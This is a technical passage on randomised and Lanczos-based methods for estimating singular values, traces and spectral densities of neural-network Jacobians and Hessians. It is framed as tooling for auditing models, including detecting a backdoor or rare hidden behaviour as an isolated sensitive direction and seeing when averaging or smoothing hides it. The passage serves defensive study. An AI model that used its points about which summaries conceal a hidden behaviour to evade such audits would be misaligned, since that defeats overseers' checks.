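No approximation of rank $k$ can have a Frobenius error below $(\sum_{j>k} \sigma_j^2)^{1/2}$ or a spectral error below $\sigma_{k+1}$. The other factors in the bounds come from using random vectors. With exactly $k$ random vectors, there is a fair chance that some leading direction hardly appears in any combination of them. The $p$ extra vectors make this less likely, so the factors fall as $p$ grows. For $k = 10$, the factor in the Frobenius bound is 3.3 at $p = 2$, 1.9 at $p = 5$ and 1.5 at $p = 10$. Halko and colleagues recommend $p = 5$ or $p = 10$ and see little reason to go beyond $p = k$.

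The sum over the discarded singular values matters more. Each column of $Y$ mixes the leading directions with thousands of weak ones, which can together outweigh the leading ones if there are enough of them. Two spectra from Struski and colleagues' speed tests show the difference. Suppose $J$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, $k = p = 10$, and the largest singular value is 1.

If $\sigma_j = 1/j^2$, the singular values decay fast and the spectral bound is 0.038. This limits the error in each singular value too. Since $\|Jx\|^2 = \|Bx\|^2 + \|Ex\|^2$ for every $x$, the estimates $\hat\sigma_i$ satisfy

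$$\hat\sigma_i^2 \le \sigma_i^2 \le \hat\sigma_i^2 + \|E\|^2.$$

An error of 0.038 therefore puts $\hat\sigma_1$ within 0.07 per cent of its true value. The guarantee is much weaker for the fifth singular value, which is 0.04 but could be estimated as low as 0.014.

If $\sigma_j = 1/j^{0.1}$, the singular values decay slowly and the bound is 39, which is uninformative because $\|E\|$ can never exceed the largest singular value, 1. The method also fails here. It would estimate $\sigma_1$ at little more than half its true value, because a typical column of $Y$ points in a direction with a gain of about 0.5.

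Single-layer Jacobians are likely to have this problem, because many of their singular values may lie close to 1. One remedy is to apply the algorithm to $J - I$, the layer's correction to the identity, which needs no extra products because $(J - I)\omega = J\omega - \omega$. If the correction's singular values decay fast, $I + QB$ approximates $J$ well. This approximation changes only vectors with a component along the rows of $B$, so a $2\ell \times 2\ell$ matrix is enough to find all of its singular values that differ from 1.

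### Subspace iteration and block Krylov methods

Another remedy for slow decay is to multiply by the Jacobian more often. Subspace iteration replaces $Y = J\Omega$ by

$$Y = (JJ^\top)^q J\Omega,$$

which is power iteration on $\ell$ vectors at once. The matrix $(JJ^\top)^q J$ has the same singular vectors as $J$, but its singular values are $\sigma_j^{2q+1}$, so the weak directions fade. Saibaba, Hart and van Bloemen Waanders (2020), in *Randomized Algorithms for Generalized Singular Value Decomposition with Application to Sensitivity Analysis*, use this method where each product means solving differential equations. It takes $(q+1)\ell$ products with the matrix and as many with its transpose.

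After $q$ rounds, the spectral bound has $\sigma_j^{2q+1}$ in place of each $\sigma_j$, with a $(2q+1)$-th root over the whole right-hand side. For the fast spectrum, one round (80 products) lowers the bound from 0.038 to 0.013, which determines the fifth singular value to within about 5 per cent. For the slow spectrum, the bound is still 1.29 after two rounds and reaches 0.92 only after five, at 240 products. No rank-10 approximation of the slow spectrum can have an error below 0.79.

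If the program multiplies repeatedly without orthogonalising, rounding errors destroy all information about singular values smaller than $\mu^{1/(2q+1)}\sigma_1$, where $\mu$ is the relative rounding error. In single precision with $q = 2$, this means losing everything below about 4 per cent of the largest singular value. Orthogonalising after every multiplication prevents the loss and adds little computation.

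Subspace iteration also wastes information in the same way as power iteration, since it discards all but the last block of vectors. Randomised block Krylov methods keep them all and look for the best approximation in the space spanned by

$$J\Omega,\; (JJ^\top)J\Omega,\; \ldots,\; (JJ^\top)^q J\Omega.$$

Musco and Musco (2015), in *Randomized Block Krylov Methods for Stronger and Faster Approximate Singular Value Decomposition*, compared how many rounds each method needs to reach $\|E\| \le (1 + \varepsilon)\sigma_{k+1}$, whatever the gaps between the singular values. Subspace iteration needs on the order of $\log n/\varepsilon$ rounds and block Krylov on the order of $\log n/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Block Krylov needs fewer for the same reason that Lanczos needs fewer than power iteration. It also did substantially better in their experiments, but it needs more memory because it stores $q +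 1$ blocks where subspace iteration stores one.

The auditor can choose the block size $b$ to suit the hardware. *Does block size matter in randomized block Krylov low-rank approximation?* (Chen, Epperly and colleagues, 2025) proves that about $k/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ products are enough for any block size from 1 to $k$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Smaller blocks generally did better in the experiments in *Superlinear Convergence of Randomized Block Lanczos Algorithm* (Yuan, Gu and Li, 2018), but they give a GPU less work to do in parallel. Very small blocks can also miss directions, because in exact arithmetic a block of $b$ vectors can find at most $b$ of the directions that share exactly the same singular value. Single-vector Lanczos would find only one, so an auditor counting sensitive directions would get too low a number.

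### A good approximation can have poor singular vectors

A small $\|E\|$ relative to $\sigma_{k+1}$ does not guarantee that the algorithm has found the leading singular vectors. Musco and Musco give an example with $k = 10$ in which eleven squared singular values equal 10 and ten thousand equal 1. Ten directions cannot span the space of the eleven strongest, so projecting onto any ten leaves a squared spectral error of 10. Even ten directions with squared singular value 1 would therefore count as optimal, and their squared Frobenius error would be within 1 per cent of the best possible, because the ten thousand weak directions contribute most of that sum.

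Musco and Musco applied a simple randomised method with $k = 30$ to a real network of products that Amazon customers buy together. Its error was within 0.1 per cent of the optimum in the Frobenius norm and within 4 per cent in the spectral norm, but the directions it found were much worse than the true singular vectors.

They therefore proved a stronger guarantee for both subspace iteration and block Krylov. If $z_i$ is the $i$-th output direction that the algorithm returns, then with high probability

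$$\big|\sigma_i^2 - \|J^\top z_i\|^2\big| \le \varepsilon\, \sigma_{k+1}^2 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \ldots, k.$$

Each direction then has almost as much gain as the true singular vector of the same rank, although it may be a mixture of several true singular vectors when their singular values are close together. An auditor who wants to inspect the sensitive directions needs this guarantee. For subspace iteration, the guarantee requires the final decomposition of the small matrix, because $Q$ alone is a basis in no particular order.

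### Reading the data only once

The algorithm needs the finished $Q$ before it can compute $B$, so it multiplies by the Jacobian in two rounds. This hardly matters with one prompt, but if the matrix combines Jacobians from many prompts, the second round means running every prompt again. One-pass methods collect all they need in a single round as a sketch, a small compressed version of the matrix.

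Halko and colleagues draw another random matrix $\Psi$ on the output side and compute $Y = J\Omega$ and $Z = J^\top\Psi$ in the same pass. Orthogonalising $Y$ and $Z$ gives bases $Q$ and $P$, and the approximation has the form $J \approx QCP^\top$. They find the small matrix $C$ without using $J$ again, by solving

$$Q^\top Y \approx C\,(P^\top \Omega), \qquad P^\top Z \approx C^\top (Q^\top \Psi).$$

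The generalised Nyström method uses the same two products in a single formula, where $^+$ denotes the pseudoinverse:

$$J \approx Y\,(\Psi^\top Y)^{+} Z^\top.$$

Both methods lose accuracy because they invert small matrices that can be nearly singular, and the inversion then magnifies whatever the sketch missed. For symmetric matrices, Halko and colleagues warn that the error can grow by a factor of $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest singular value of $Q^\top\Omega$. Using extra random vectors reduces this error.

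The sketches $Y$ and $Z$ depend linearly on $J$, so machines that share the same $\Omega$ and $\Psi$ can process different prompts and add their sketches to get the sketch of the summed Jacobian.

Frequent Directions, which Edo Liberty introduced in 2013, uses no randomness. It reads the matrix row by row, each row costing one VJP, and stores the rows in a table with $\ell$ lines. When the table is full, it computes the table's singular values and subtracts the smallest squared value, $\delta$, from all the squared values, which frees at least one line. No direction loses more than $\delta$ of its squared gain in this step, while the table as a whole loses $\ell\delta$. The total available is $\|J\|_F^2$, so the final table $S$ satisfies

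$$0 \le \|Jx\|^2 - \|Sx\|^2 \le \frac{\|J\|_F^2}{\ell}$$

for every unit vector $x$. Two machines can merge their tables by stacking them and shrinking the result back to $\ell$ lines, and the same guarantee holds for the combined data. A sharper version of the bound replaces the right-hand side by $\sum_{j>k}\sigma_j^2/(\ell - k)$, for any $k$ below $\ell$. With 20 lines and the fast spectrum from above, this limits the error in a squared gain to 0.00003. With the slow spectrum, even 1,000 lines allow an error of 0.97, when the largest squared gain is 1.

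The table compares the methods. In it, $\ell = k + p$, and one stored vector is a column or row whose length matches the Jacobian's input or output.

| Method | Products | Vectors stored | Products at once, per input | Guarantee | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanczos, $m$ steps | $2m$ | up to $2m$ | 1 | Relative error $\varepsilon$ in $\sigma_1^2$ after about $\log n/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ steps | A few large singular values |
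| Randomised SVD | $2\ell$ | $2\ell$ | $\ell$ | Average error bounded by the discarded singular values | Fast decay |
| Subspace iteration, $q$ rounds | $(2q+2)\ell$ | about $2\ell$ | $\ell$ | $(1+\varepsilon)\sigma_{k+1}$ after about $\log n/\varepsilon$ rounds | Moderate decay, little memory |
| Block Krylov, block size $b$, $q$ rounds | $(2q+2)b$ | up to $(2q+2)b$ | $b$ | $(1+\varepsilon)\sigma_{k+1}$ after about $\log n/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ rounds, for $b = k$ | Slow decay, many directions |
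| One-pass random sketch | about $2\ell$ | about $2\ell$ | all | Weaker than randomised SVD | Sums of Jacobians, each read once |
| Frequent Directions | one per row | $\ell$ | many rows | Squared gains within $\lVert J\rVert_F^2/\ell$, with certainty | Long streams of rows |

When only the largest singular value is needed, few methods do better than Lanczos. The 47 steps in its gap-free bound take about 94 matrix-vector products, and they are enough even for the slowly decaying spectrum on which subspace iteration performed poorly.

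### Checking the error afterwards

The bounds above depend on singular values that the auditor does not know. Halko and colleagues therefore describe a test that needs only the finished $Q$. Draw $r$ new random vectors $g_1, \ldots, g_r$ with normally distributed entries, and for each compute

$$Eg_i = Jg_i - Q(Q^\top J g_i),$$

which takes one JVP. Then, for any $\alpha > 1$,

$$\|E\| \le \alpha\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \max_i \|E g_i\|,$$

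with a probability of failure of at most $\alpha^{-r}$. With $\alpha = 10$ and six vectors, the test fails at most once in a million times.

Unlike the residual check for power iteration, this test can rule out a singular value much larger than the estimate, because $\sigma_1^2$ is at most $\hat\sigma_1^2 + \|E\|^2$. Suppose $\hat\sigma_1 = 1$ and the longest of the vectors $Eg_i$ has length 0.03. Six vectors with $\alpha = 10$ then bound $\sigma_1$ to at most 2.8 per cent above the estimate. If the longest vector still has length 0.03, twenty vectors with $\alpha = 2$ tighten this to 0.1 per cent and fail about as rarely.

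The test is most useful when the singular values decay fast. A typical $\|Eg_i\|$ is close to $\|E\|_F$, so thousands of weak directions can make the limit very loose. In the slow example, the limit would be about 250. The auditor would at least know that the result is not certified, and could add random vectors until the limit is low enough.

### Two parameter Jacobians

Cao and Zhang (2026), in *Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks*, used randomised SVD to improve networks after training. For a network that approximates a function of two variables, they computed the leading right singular vectors of the parameter Jacobian and then solved for the best linear correction within their span. This reduced the mean squared test error from about $10^{-6}$ to nearly $10^{-12}$ in less than a second on one GPU. The correction requires only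 a good subspace, so the exact singular values and the order of the vectors hardly matter.

In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) applied the method to a much harder task, counting the independent changes to a layer's weights that leave a trained network's outputs on 10,000 images unchanged. To first order, this count is the number of weights minus the rank of the layer's parameter Jacobian. In their widest image classifier, the Jacobians of the second and third hidden layers each have 100,000 rows, one for each of ten outputs on each image, and 262,656 columns. Each would take up 210 gigabytes in double precision.

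Lanzillotta and Hofmann began with 32 random vectors and two rounds of subspace iteration, then repeatedly doubled the number of vectors, up to 8,192. At each size they ran the test with six new vectors. They accepted a rank only if the remaining singular values, plus the error bound from the test, were below a billionth of the largest singular value. At the end of training, the method determined the rank of the third hidden layer in two training runs. For the second hidden layer, all 8,192 computed singular values were above the threshold, so they could report only that the rank is at least 8,192. This lower bound holds because the computed singular values cannot exceed the true ones, apart from rounding.

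A sketch of the maximum size takes 49,152 products, each covering all 10,000 images. It needs this many because the rank depends on singular values a billion times smaller than the largest. An auditor who wants only the ten most sensitive directions can stop far earlier if the spectrum decays fast enough for the test to confirm them.

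## Estimating traces and whole spectra from random vectors

Lanczos and randomised SVD find the few strongest directions of a Jacobian. An auditor may also want to know the total gain across all directions, how many directions it is spread across, and how the singular values are distributed. Multiplying the Jacobian by a few random vectors, called test vectors, is enough to estimate all three, with an error the auditor can calculate.

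### Hutchinson's estimator

The trace of a square matrix $A$ is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The trace of the Gram matrix $G = J^\top J$ is therefore the sum of the squared singular values, or $\|J\|_F^2$. Computing it exactly takes one product per column of $J$. Hutchinson's estimator, which Girard proposed in 1987 and Hutchinson developed two years later, usually needs far fewer. It uses a test vector $z$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

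$$z^\top A z = \sum_i A_{ii} z_i^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} A_{ij} z_i z_j.$$

On average $z_i^2$ is 1 and $z_i z_j$ is 0, so the average of the whole expression is the trace. For the Gram matrix, $z^\top J^\top J z$ is just $\|Jz\|^2$, so each test vector takes one JVP and no VJP. With $N$ test vectors the estimate is

$$\|J\|_F^2 \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^N \|J z_k\|^2.$$

VJPs with random output vectors work equally well, because $J$ and $J^\top$ have the same singular values.

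In the two-variable example, the test vector $(1, 1)$ gives $(3, 9)$, with squared length 90, and $(1, -1)$ gives $(3, -1)$, with squared length 10. The average is 50, which is the sum of the eigenvalues 45 and 5.

For a symmetric matrix, the variance of the estimate depends on the kind of test vector:

$$\text{Gaussian: } \frac{2}{N}\sum_i \lambda_i^2, \qquad \pm 1: \; \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i \ne j} A_{ij}^2.$$

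A Gaussian vector has the same distribution after any rotation, so we can write it in the eigenvector basis of $A$. In that basis, $z^\top A z$ becomes $\sum_i \lambda_i g_i^2$ with independent standard normal $g_i$, and each $g_i^2$ has variance 2. With random signs, $z_i^2$ is always 1, so the diagonal causes no error. Each pair $i < j$ adds $2A_{ij}z_iz_j$, which has variance $4A_{ij}^2$, and different pairs are uncorrelated. In the example, the variance for one vector is 4,100 with Gaussian entries and 1,600 with random signs.

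Random signs are thus never worse than Gaussian entries. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, describe another good choice, a vector with random direction and fixed length $\sqrt{n}$. The variance of the resulting estimate depends only on how far the eigenvalues lie from their mean, which suits single-layer Jacobians. If all 4,096 squared singular values lie between 0.9 and 1.1, one such vector gives the trace with a standard error of at most 0.22 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for a Gaussian vector. Epperly and colleagues advise against vectors with a single non-zero entry, which amount to sampling columns of $J$. If one column holds nearly all the gain, a sample of 32 of the 4,096 columns will almost certainly miss it.

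For Gaussian vectors, the relative standard error of the trace has a simple form. Define the effective rank as

$$r = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\, G)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(G^2)},$$

which equals $k$ if $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero. The relative error is then $\sqrt{2/(Nr)}$. With an effective rank of 50 and 32 test vectors it is $\sqrt{2/1600}$, or about 3.5 per cent. If a single direction held nearly all the gain, the same 32 vectors would leave an error of 25 per cent, and reaching 3.5 per cent would take 1,600. The auditor does not need to know $r$ beforehand, since the spread of the individual values $\|Jz_k\|^2$ gives an estimate of the error.

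Three Gaussian vectors are enough for a rough check of $\|J\|_F$. Epperly and colleagues calculate that they give the norm to within a factor of ten with 99.9 per cent probability, whatever the matrix.

### Hutch++ and XTrace

Hutchinson's estimator does worst when a few directions dominate. For a relative error $\varepsilon$ it may then need $2/\varepsilon^2$ products, or 20,000 for an error of 1 per cent. But dominant directions are exactly what low-rank approximation finds easily. Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2020), in *Hutch++*, combined the two methods:

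1. Compute a basis $Q$ from $t$ random vectors, as in randomised SVD.
2. Compute the part of the trace inside this basis, $\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top A Q)$, exactly.
3. Apply Hutchinson's estimator to what remains, by removing from each new test vector its components along $Q$.

Only the last step has any random error, and its size explains the saving. Suppose $Q$ captures the $k$ largest eigenvalues of a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning one with no negative eigenvalues. The next eigenvalue, $\lambda_{k+1}$, cannot exceed $\mathrm{tr}(A)/k$, because $k$ others are at least as large. Therefore

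$$\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2 \le \lambda_{k+1}\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i \le \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,A)^2}{k}.$$

Removing the top directions reduces the standard error by a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$, and averaging over $k$ test vectors reduces it by another $\sqrt{k}$. The relative error is therefore of order $1/k$, so about $1/\varepsilon$ products are enough for a relative error of $\varepsilon$. Meyer and colleagues proved that, up to a logarithmic factor, no method based on matrix-vector products can guarantee this accuracy for every such matrix with fewer products.

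Epperly and colleagues give an explicit limit of $5/\varepsilon + 7$ products with $A$. For a Gram matrix, only step 1 needs VJPs, because the other two steps use squared lengths. Reaching an error of 1 per cent then takes about 700 JVPs and VJPs in total, whatever the spectrum. That is far below 20,000, but Hutchinson's estimator needs only 400 JVPs when the effective rank is 50. Hutch++ is therefore mainly useful for Jacobians with a few dominant directions.

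The guarantee requires a positive semidefinite matrix. In other matrices, positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel, so the trace may be close to zero even when the random error is not. Gram matrices are always positive semidefinite.

Hutch++ uses some of its random vectors to build the basis and others to estimate the remainder, whereas *XTrace* (2023) uses every vector for both. It sets one vector aside, builds a basis from the others, and estimates the remainder with the one it set aside. It repeats this for each vector and averages the results. A matrix update avoids recomputing the basis each time, so $N$ vectors take only $2N$ products with $A$. The algorithm also returns an estimate of its error.

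Epperly and colleagues compared the methods on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices from quantum physics. When the eigenvalues decayed slowly, the methods were about equally accurate. When they decayed fast, XTrace was more accurate than Hutch++, and a version for positive semidefinite matrices was more accurate still. Like randomised SVD, Hutch++ and XTrace need two passes over the data. Nyström++, from *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (2021), needs only one.

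### Effective rank and stable rank

Effective rank requires $\mathrm{tr}(G^2)$ as well as $\mathrm{tr}(G)$. One can estimate $\mathrm{tr}(G^2)$ by averaging $\|J^\top J z\|^2$, which takes a JVP and a VJP per test vector. One can also estimate it from the JVPs already computed for Hutchinson's estimator, with no further Jacobian products. For two independent test vectors, the expected value of $(Jz_k \cdot Jz_l)^2$ is $\mathrm{tr}(G^2)$, so one can average this quantity over all pairs. The pair estimate is noisier. With 32 Gaussian vectors and 50 equal singular values, its standard error is about 10 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent using VJPs.

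Stable rank divides the trace by the largest squared singular value instead:

$$\mathrm{sr}(J) = \frac{\|J\|_F^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

Estimating the stable rank takes one trace estimate and one run of Lanczos. For the two-variable matrix, the effective rank is $50^2/(45^2 + 5^2) \approx 1.22$ and the stable rank is $50/45 \approx 1.11$. Stable rank is never larger than effective rank, and it reacts much more strongly to a single sensitive direction.

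For example, suppose all 4,096 squared singular values of a Jacobian equal 1, and a hidden behaviour raises one of them to 10. The trace rises by 0.2 per cent, less than the 0.4 per cent standard error of an estimate with 32 Gaussian vectors. Effective rank falls by 2 per cent, from 4,096 to 4,017, and stable rank falls from 4,096 to 411.

The auditor can still detect this change in the trace by using the same test vectors before and after. If the other directions have not changed, their random errors cancel, and the estimated difference is 9 with a standard error of 2.25. This requires the two Jacobians to have the same axes, which is roughly true for a model and a lightly fine-tuned copy.

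### From a test vector to a spectral density

Two spectra can have the same trace and effective rank and still look very different. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the spectral density, meaning the distribution of all the eigenvalues. For a Gram matrix it works as follows:

1. Draw a random test vector and rescale it to length 1.
2. Run $m$ steps of Lanczos on $G$ from this vector, each with one JVP and one VJP, to get the $m \times m$ tridiagonal matrix $T_m$.
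3. Compute the eigenvalues $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_m$ of $T_m$ and its unit eigenvectors. The square of the first entry of the $j$-th eigenvector is the weight $\omega_j$. The weights add up to 1.
4. Place a point of weight $\omega_j$ at each $\theta_j$. Multiplying a weight by $n$ gives the approximate number of eigenvalues that the point represents.
5. Average the results over several test vectors. For a smooth curve, replace each point with a narrow bell curve of the same weight.

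The method uses a unit test vector $z$ to give each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ a weight of $(z \cdot v_i)^2$, where $v_i$ is its eigenvector. This weight is $1/n$ on average, so the weighted distribution averages out to the true density. The $m$ points from Lanczos reproduce the weighted distribution's average of every power $\lambda^p$ up to $p = 2m - 1$.

For the two-variable matrix, the test vector $(1, 0)$ gives the exact result, with half the weight at 45 and half at 5. The test vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ gives the same two points but weights of 0.98 and 0.02. In a large matrix such errors mostly average out, because each part of the spectrum contains many eigenvalues.

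The usual measure of error is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one has to move the eigenvalues to turn one distribution into the other. Epperly and colleagues prove a bound for eigenvalues between −1 and 1. Rescaled to a Gram matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and $\lambda_1$, it limits the average error, as a fraction of $\lambda_1$, to

$$\frac{9}{m-1} + \frac{0.91}{\sqrt{Nn}}.$$

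For $n$ = 4,096 and one test vector, the second term is 1.4 per cent. The first is 9 per cent after 100 steps and 100 per cent after 10, where the bound is uninformative. More steps therefore help more than additional test vectors. The constants are pessimistic, but the number of steps does have to grow in this way. *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* (Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru, 2021) constructs matrices on which the algorithm needs at least $1/(8t)$ products for an error of $t$ times the range of the eigenvalues.

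The method works well for measuring the share of eigenvalues in a given range. In *WinQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied it to the loss Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. They used a Llama model with a billion parameters as it was being trained to work with 3-bit weights. The share of eigenvalues within 0.001 of zero rose from 7 to 41 per cent over 80,000 training steps, which helped to explain why training had slowed.

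### Isolated eigenvalues

A backdoor or another rare behaviour might add only one or two sensitive directions to a Jacobian. Each would appear as one eigenvalue among thousands, with a weight of about $1/n$ in the spectrum. Moving one of 4,096 eigenvalues across the whole range changes the Wasserstein distance by 0.02 per cent of that range. Two spectra could therefore agree to within 1.4 per cent and still differ greatly in dozens of eigenvalues.

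If such an eigenvalue is well above all the others, Lanczos will usually find its position within a few steps, however small its weight. It will then appear in the list of points, although a smoothed plot with a linear vertical axis will hide it. If it lies among the others, the auditor cannot distinguish it from its neighbours in the density.

Even when Lanczos finds an eigenvalue, the weight from one test vector is unreliable. About one time in 13, it is less than a hundredth of $1/n$, so we cannot use it to tell whether a point represents one eigenvalue or several. A weight many orders of magnitude below $1/n$ suggests that the point is a ghost produced by rounding errors.

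Small eigenvalues are also hard to separate. As a rule of thumb, Meterez and colleagues expect $m$ steps to resolve eigenvalues down to about $\lambda_1/m^2$. Ten steps would therefore resolve eigenvalues down to about 1 per cent of the largest, while their own runs of 1,200 steps reached less than a millionth. Ten points are too few to show the structure they found in many of their language-model spectra, which was a group of large eigenvalues, about as many as there were tokens in the vocabulary, followed by a long power-law tail.

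### Spectra of models with 70 and 120 billion parameters

The largest applications of stochastic Lanczos quadrature are to the loss Hessian, not the input-output Jacobian. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the Hessian has 70 billion rows and columns, and one Lanczos vector takes 280 gigabytes in single precision.

In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) distributed the layers of such a model, DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama, over eight H200 GPUs. The software computed exact Hessian-vector products by differentiating twice. The earlier Lanczos vectors did not fit in memory, so the software could not reorthogonalise against them. Tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters had produced several ghosts within 25 steps, so Granziol recommended using fewer than 20 steps and generally used 10 for the largest models. Each run used one test vector and took three hours.

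On Wikipedia text, the ten points ranged from about −82,000 to 21,000. One point, at 0.0145, had a weight that rounds to 1.0000. The other nine had a combined weight of $7 \times 10^{-10}$, or about 50 of the 70 billion eigenvalues. Ten steps revealed some extreme eigenvalues but nothing about the shape of the rest of the spectrum. On news articles, the central point was at 0.000001, and Granziol could not tell whether the eigenvalues there were exactly zero or only very small.

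Some of the extreme points are doubtful too. In the news run, a point at about −71,000 had a weight of $1.2 \times 10^{-15}$, around 12,000 times smaller than $1/n$. A genuine eigenvalue would get a weight this small less than once in a hundred runs, and the point is close to another at −72,000, so it may well be a ghost.

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, made the products much faster by splitting the weights themselves across GPUs. They replaced the second differentiation with a difference between two gradients of the loss $L$:

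$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + hv) - \nabla L(\theta - hv)}{2h}.$$

A larger step size $h$ increases the error from ignoring higher derivatives, which grows with $h^2$, but reduces the rounding error, which grows with $1/h$. Granziol and Juarev put the typical error of a product computed with the best step size at about $10^{-5}$ in float32, the standard 32-bit format, and $10^{-2}$ in bfloat16, the 16-bit format many language models run in.

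A poor choice of $h$ can remove the isolated eigenvalues an auditor is looking for. In a model with 160 million parameters, these eigenvalues stood out clearly for $h$ between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. At $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$ they disappeared, and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, one product took 22 seconds on eight GPUs for a batch of 80 text sequences. HessFormer took 90 seconds for 32 sequences. The rest of the Lanczos computation added less than 2 per cent to the running time. The largest model that Granziol and Juarev analysed was OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. They again used ten steps without reorthogonalisation, on sequences of only 64 tokens, and called the resulting plot "only indicative".

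They also tested the common shortcut of treating the Hessian as block-diagonal, which ignores interactions between layers. For each layer, they compared the full product $Hv$ with a product that used only that layer's part of $v$. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the average relative error was 0.94, and the cosine similarity between the two results was 0.31. If all the blocks were equally strong, the error for 28 layers would be about 0.98, so the shortcut did little better than it would on a matrix with no block structure. It did worse on a code model with 1.3 billion parameters, where the relative error was 1.21 and the cosine similarity was nearly zero.

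### What carries over to Jacobians

The algorithm works the same way for Jacobians. For a middle-layer Jacobian, memory is no longer an obstacle, so the auditor can reorthogonalise fully and run more than ten steps. An isolated direction also has a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-4}$ instead of $10^{-11}$. And since a Gram matrix has no negative eigenvalues, Lanczos only needs to resolve large eigenvalues at one end of the spectrum. For a Hessian, it must resolve them at both ends, which Meterez and colleagues estimate halves the useful number of steps.

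Automatic differentiation makes the step size $h$ unnecessary, but low precision can still introduce errors. Suppose JVPs and VJPs in bfloat16 also have errors of about 1 per cent. This hardly matters for a trace, because an error of 1 per cent in $Jz$ changes its squared length by at most about 2 per cent. It matters more for the density, because an error of 1 per cent of $\lambda_1$ in products with the Gram matrix can obscure every singular value below a tenth of $\sigma_1$. With Golub–Kahan bidiagonalisation, the threshold is about a hundredth of $\sigma_1$.

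Storing the Lanczos vectors in 16 bits seems safe only for short runs. Granziol and Juarev saw little difference between bfloat16 and float32 storage, but Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy with float16, another 16-bit format, in their much longer runs. Float32 was as accurate as double precision.

The Hessian spectra relate mainly to the parameter Jacobian and do not show how sensitive a model's output is to its internal states. The Gauss–Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that Meterez and colleagues also analysed, is the Gram matrix of the parameter Jacobian, weighted by the curvature of the loss.

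The failure of the block-diagonal shortcut also suggests a check for Jacobians computed separately for each token position. An auditor can multiply the full Jacobian by a random vector covering all positions, then repeat the product with the vector set to zero everywhere except one position. If the two results differ greatly at that position's output, much of the effect on that output comes from other positions, and the spectrum of the single-position Jacobian misses it.

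## Four ways to summarise Jacobians over a dataset

Matrix-free methods give the spectrum of one Jacobian, but an audit may cover thousands of prompts. An auditor can average the Jacobians and then compute singular values, or compute each Jacobian's singular values and then average those. The two methods give different results, and a rare unsafe computation that is obvious in one can be almost absent from the other.

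### Definitions

Let $J_1, \ldots, J_N$ be the Jacobians for $N$ inputs, where an input means a prompt together with a token position. The mean Jacobian is their entry-by-entry average, and the mean Gram matrix is the average of their Gram matrices:

$$\bar J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i J_i, \qquad M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i J_i^\top J_i.$$

For a unit direction $v$, the number $v^\top M v$ is the average of $\|J_i v\|^2$. The square root of an eigenvalue of $M$ is therefore the root-mean-square gain along the corresponding eigenvector.

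The stacked Jacobian $S$ places all the $J_i$ on top of one another in one tall matrix. Its Gram matrix is the sum of the individual ones:

$$S^\top S = \sum_i J_i^\top J_i = N M.$$

So the right singular vectors of $S$ are the eigenvectors of $M$, and the singular values of $S$ are $\sqrt N$ times the root-mean-square gains. Unlike $M$, $S$ also shows which inputs use each direction $v$. The left singular vector paired with $v$ consists of $N$ blocks, one per input, and the length of block $i$ is proportional to $\|J_i v\|$. One JVP with $v$ per input gives the same lengths without storing $S$.

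The distribution of per-input spectra is a list of singular values for each $J_i$, without the singular vectors. The lists have to stay separate, because pooled values of 10, 10, 1 and 1 could come from two inputs with one sensitive direction each, or from one input with two sensitive directions and another with none.

| Summary | What it contains | Audit question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Jacobian | One matrix | Which changes to the internal state push the output the same way in most contexts? |
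| Mean Gram matrix | One matrix | Along which directions is the model sensitive on these data, whatever the effect? |
| Stacked Jacobian | $N$ matrices | Which inputs are responsible for a given sensitive direction? |
| Per-input spectra | $N$ lists of numbers | How many inputs have an unusually large gain, or one concentrated in few directions? |

### Cancellation in the mean Jacobian

Suppose one input has the Jacobian $A$ from the two-variable example, and another has $-A$. Then

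$$\bar J = \tfrac12(A - A) = 0, \qquad M = \tfrac12(A^\top A + A^\top A) = A^\top A.$$

The mean Jacobian suggests that nothing affects the output. Squaring each Jacobian before averaging removes its sign, so the mean Gram matrix still gives gains of 6.71 and 2.24.

Something similar can happen in a language model when the context reverses the meaning of a feature. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt that adds the rule "today is opposite day". They write the gain of the mean Jacobian as a product, which for a single target position is

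$$\|\bar J v\| = \rho(v)\,a(v),$$

where $a(v)$ is the average of $\|J_i v\|$ and $\rho(v)$, the coherence, lies between 0 and 1. Coherence is 1 if every input responds to $v$ in the same output direction. If 1,000 inputs respond equally strongly but in independent random directions, it is only about 0.03.

The test used small transformers trained to track hidden states. A key token showed whether the next observation would give a state correctly or inverted. If the observation is correct with probability $(1+\psi)/2$, the coherence for an ideal predictor is exactly $\psi$. At $\psi = 0$ the two signs cancel, and the state disappears from the mean Jacobian even though the predictor uses it in every context. In the trained transformers, coherence at $\psi = 0$ was well above zero, so the cancellation was only partial.

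How much the averaging has removed follows from an identity:

$$M = \bar J^\top \bar J + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (J_i - \bar J)^\top (J_i - \bar J).$$

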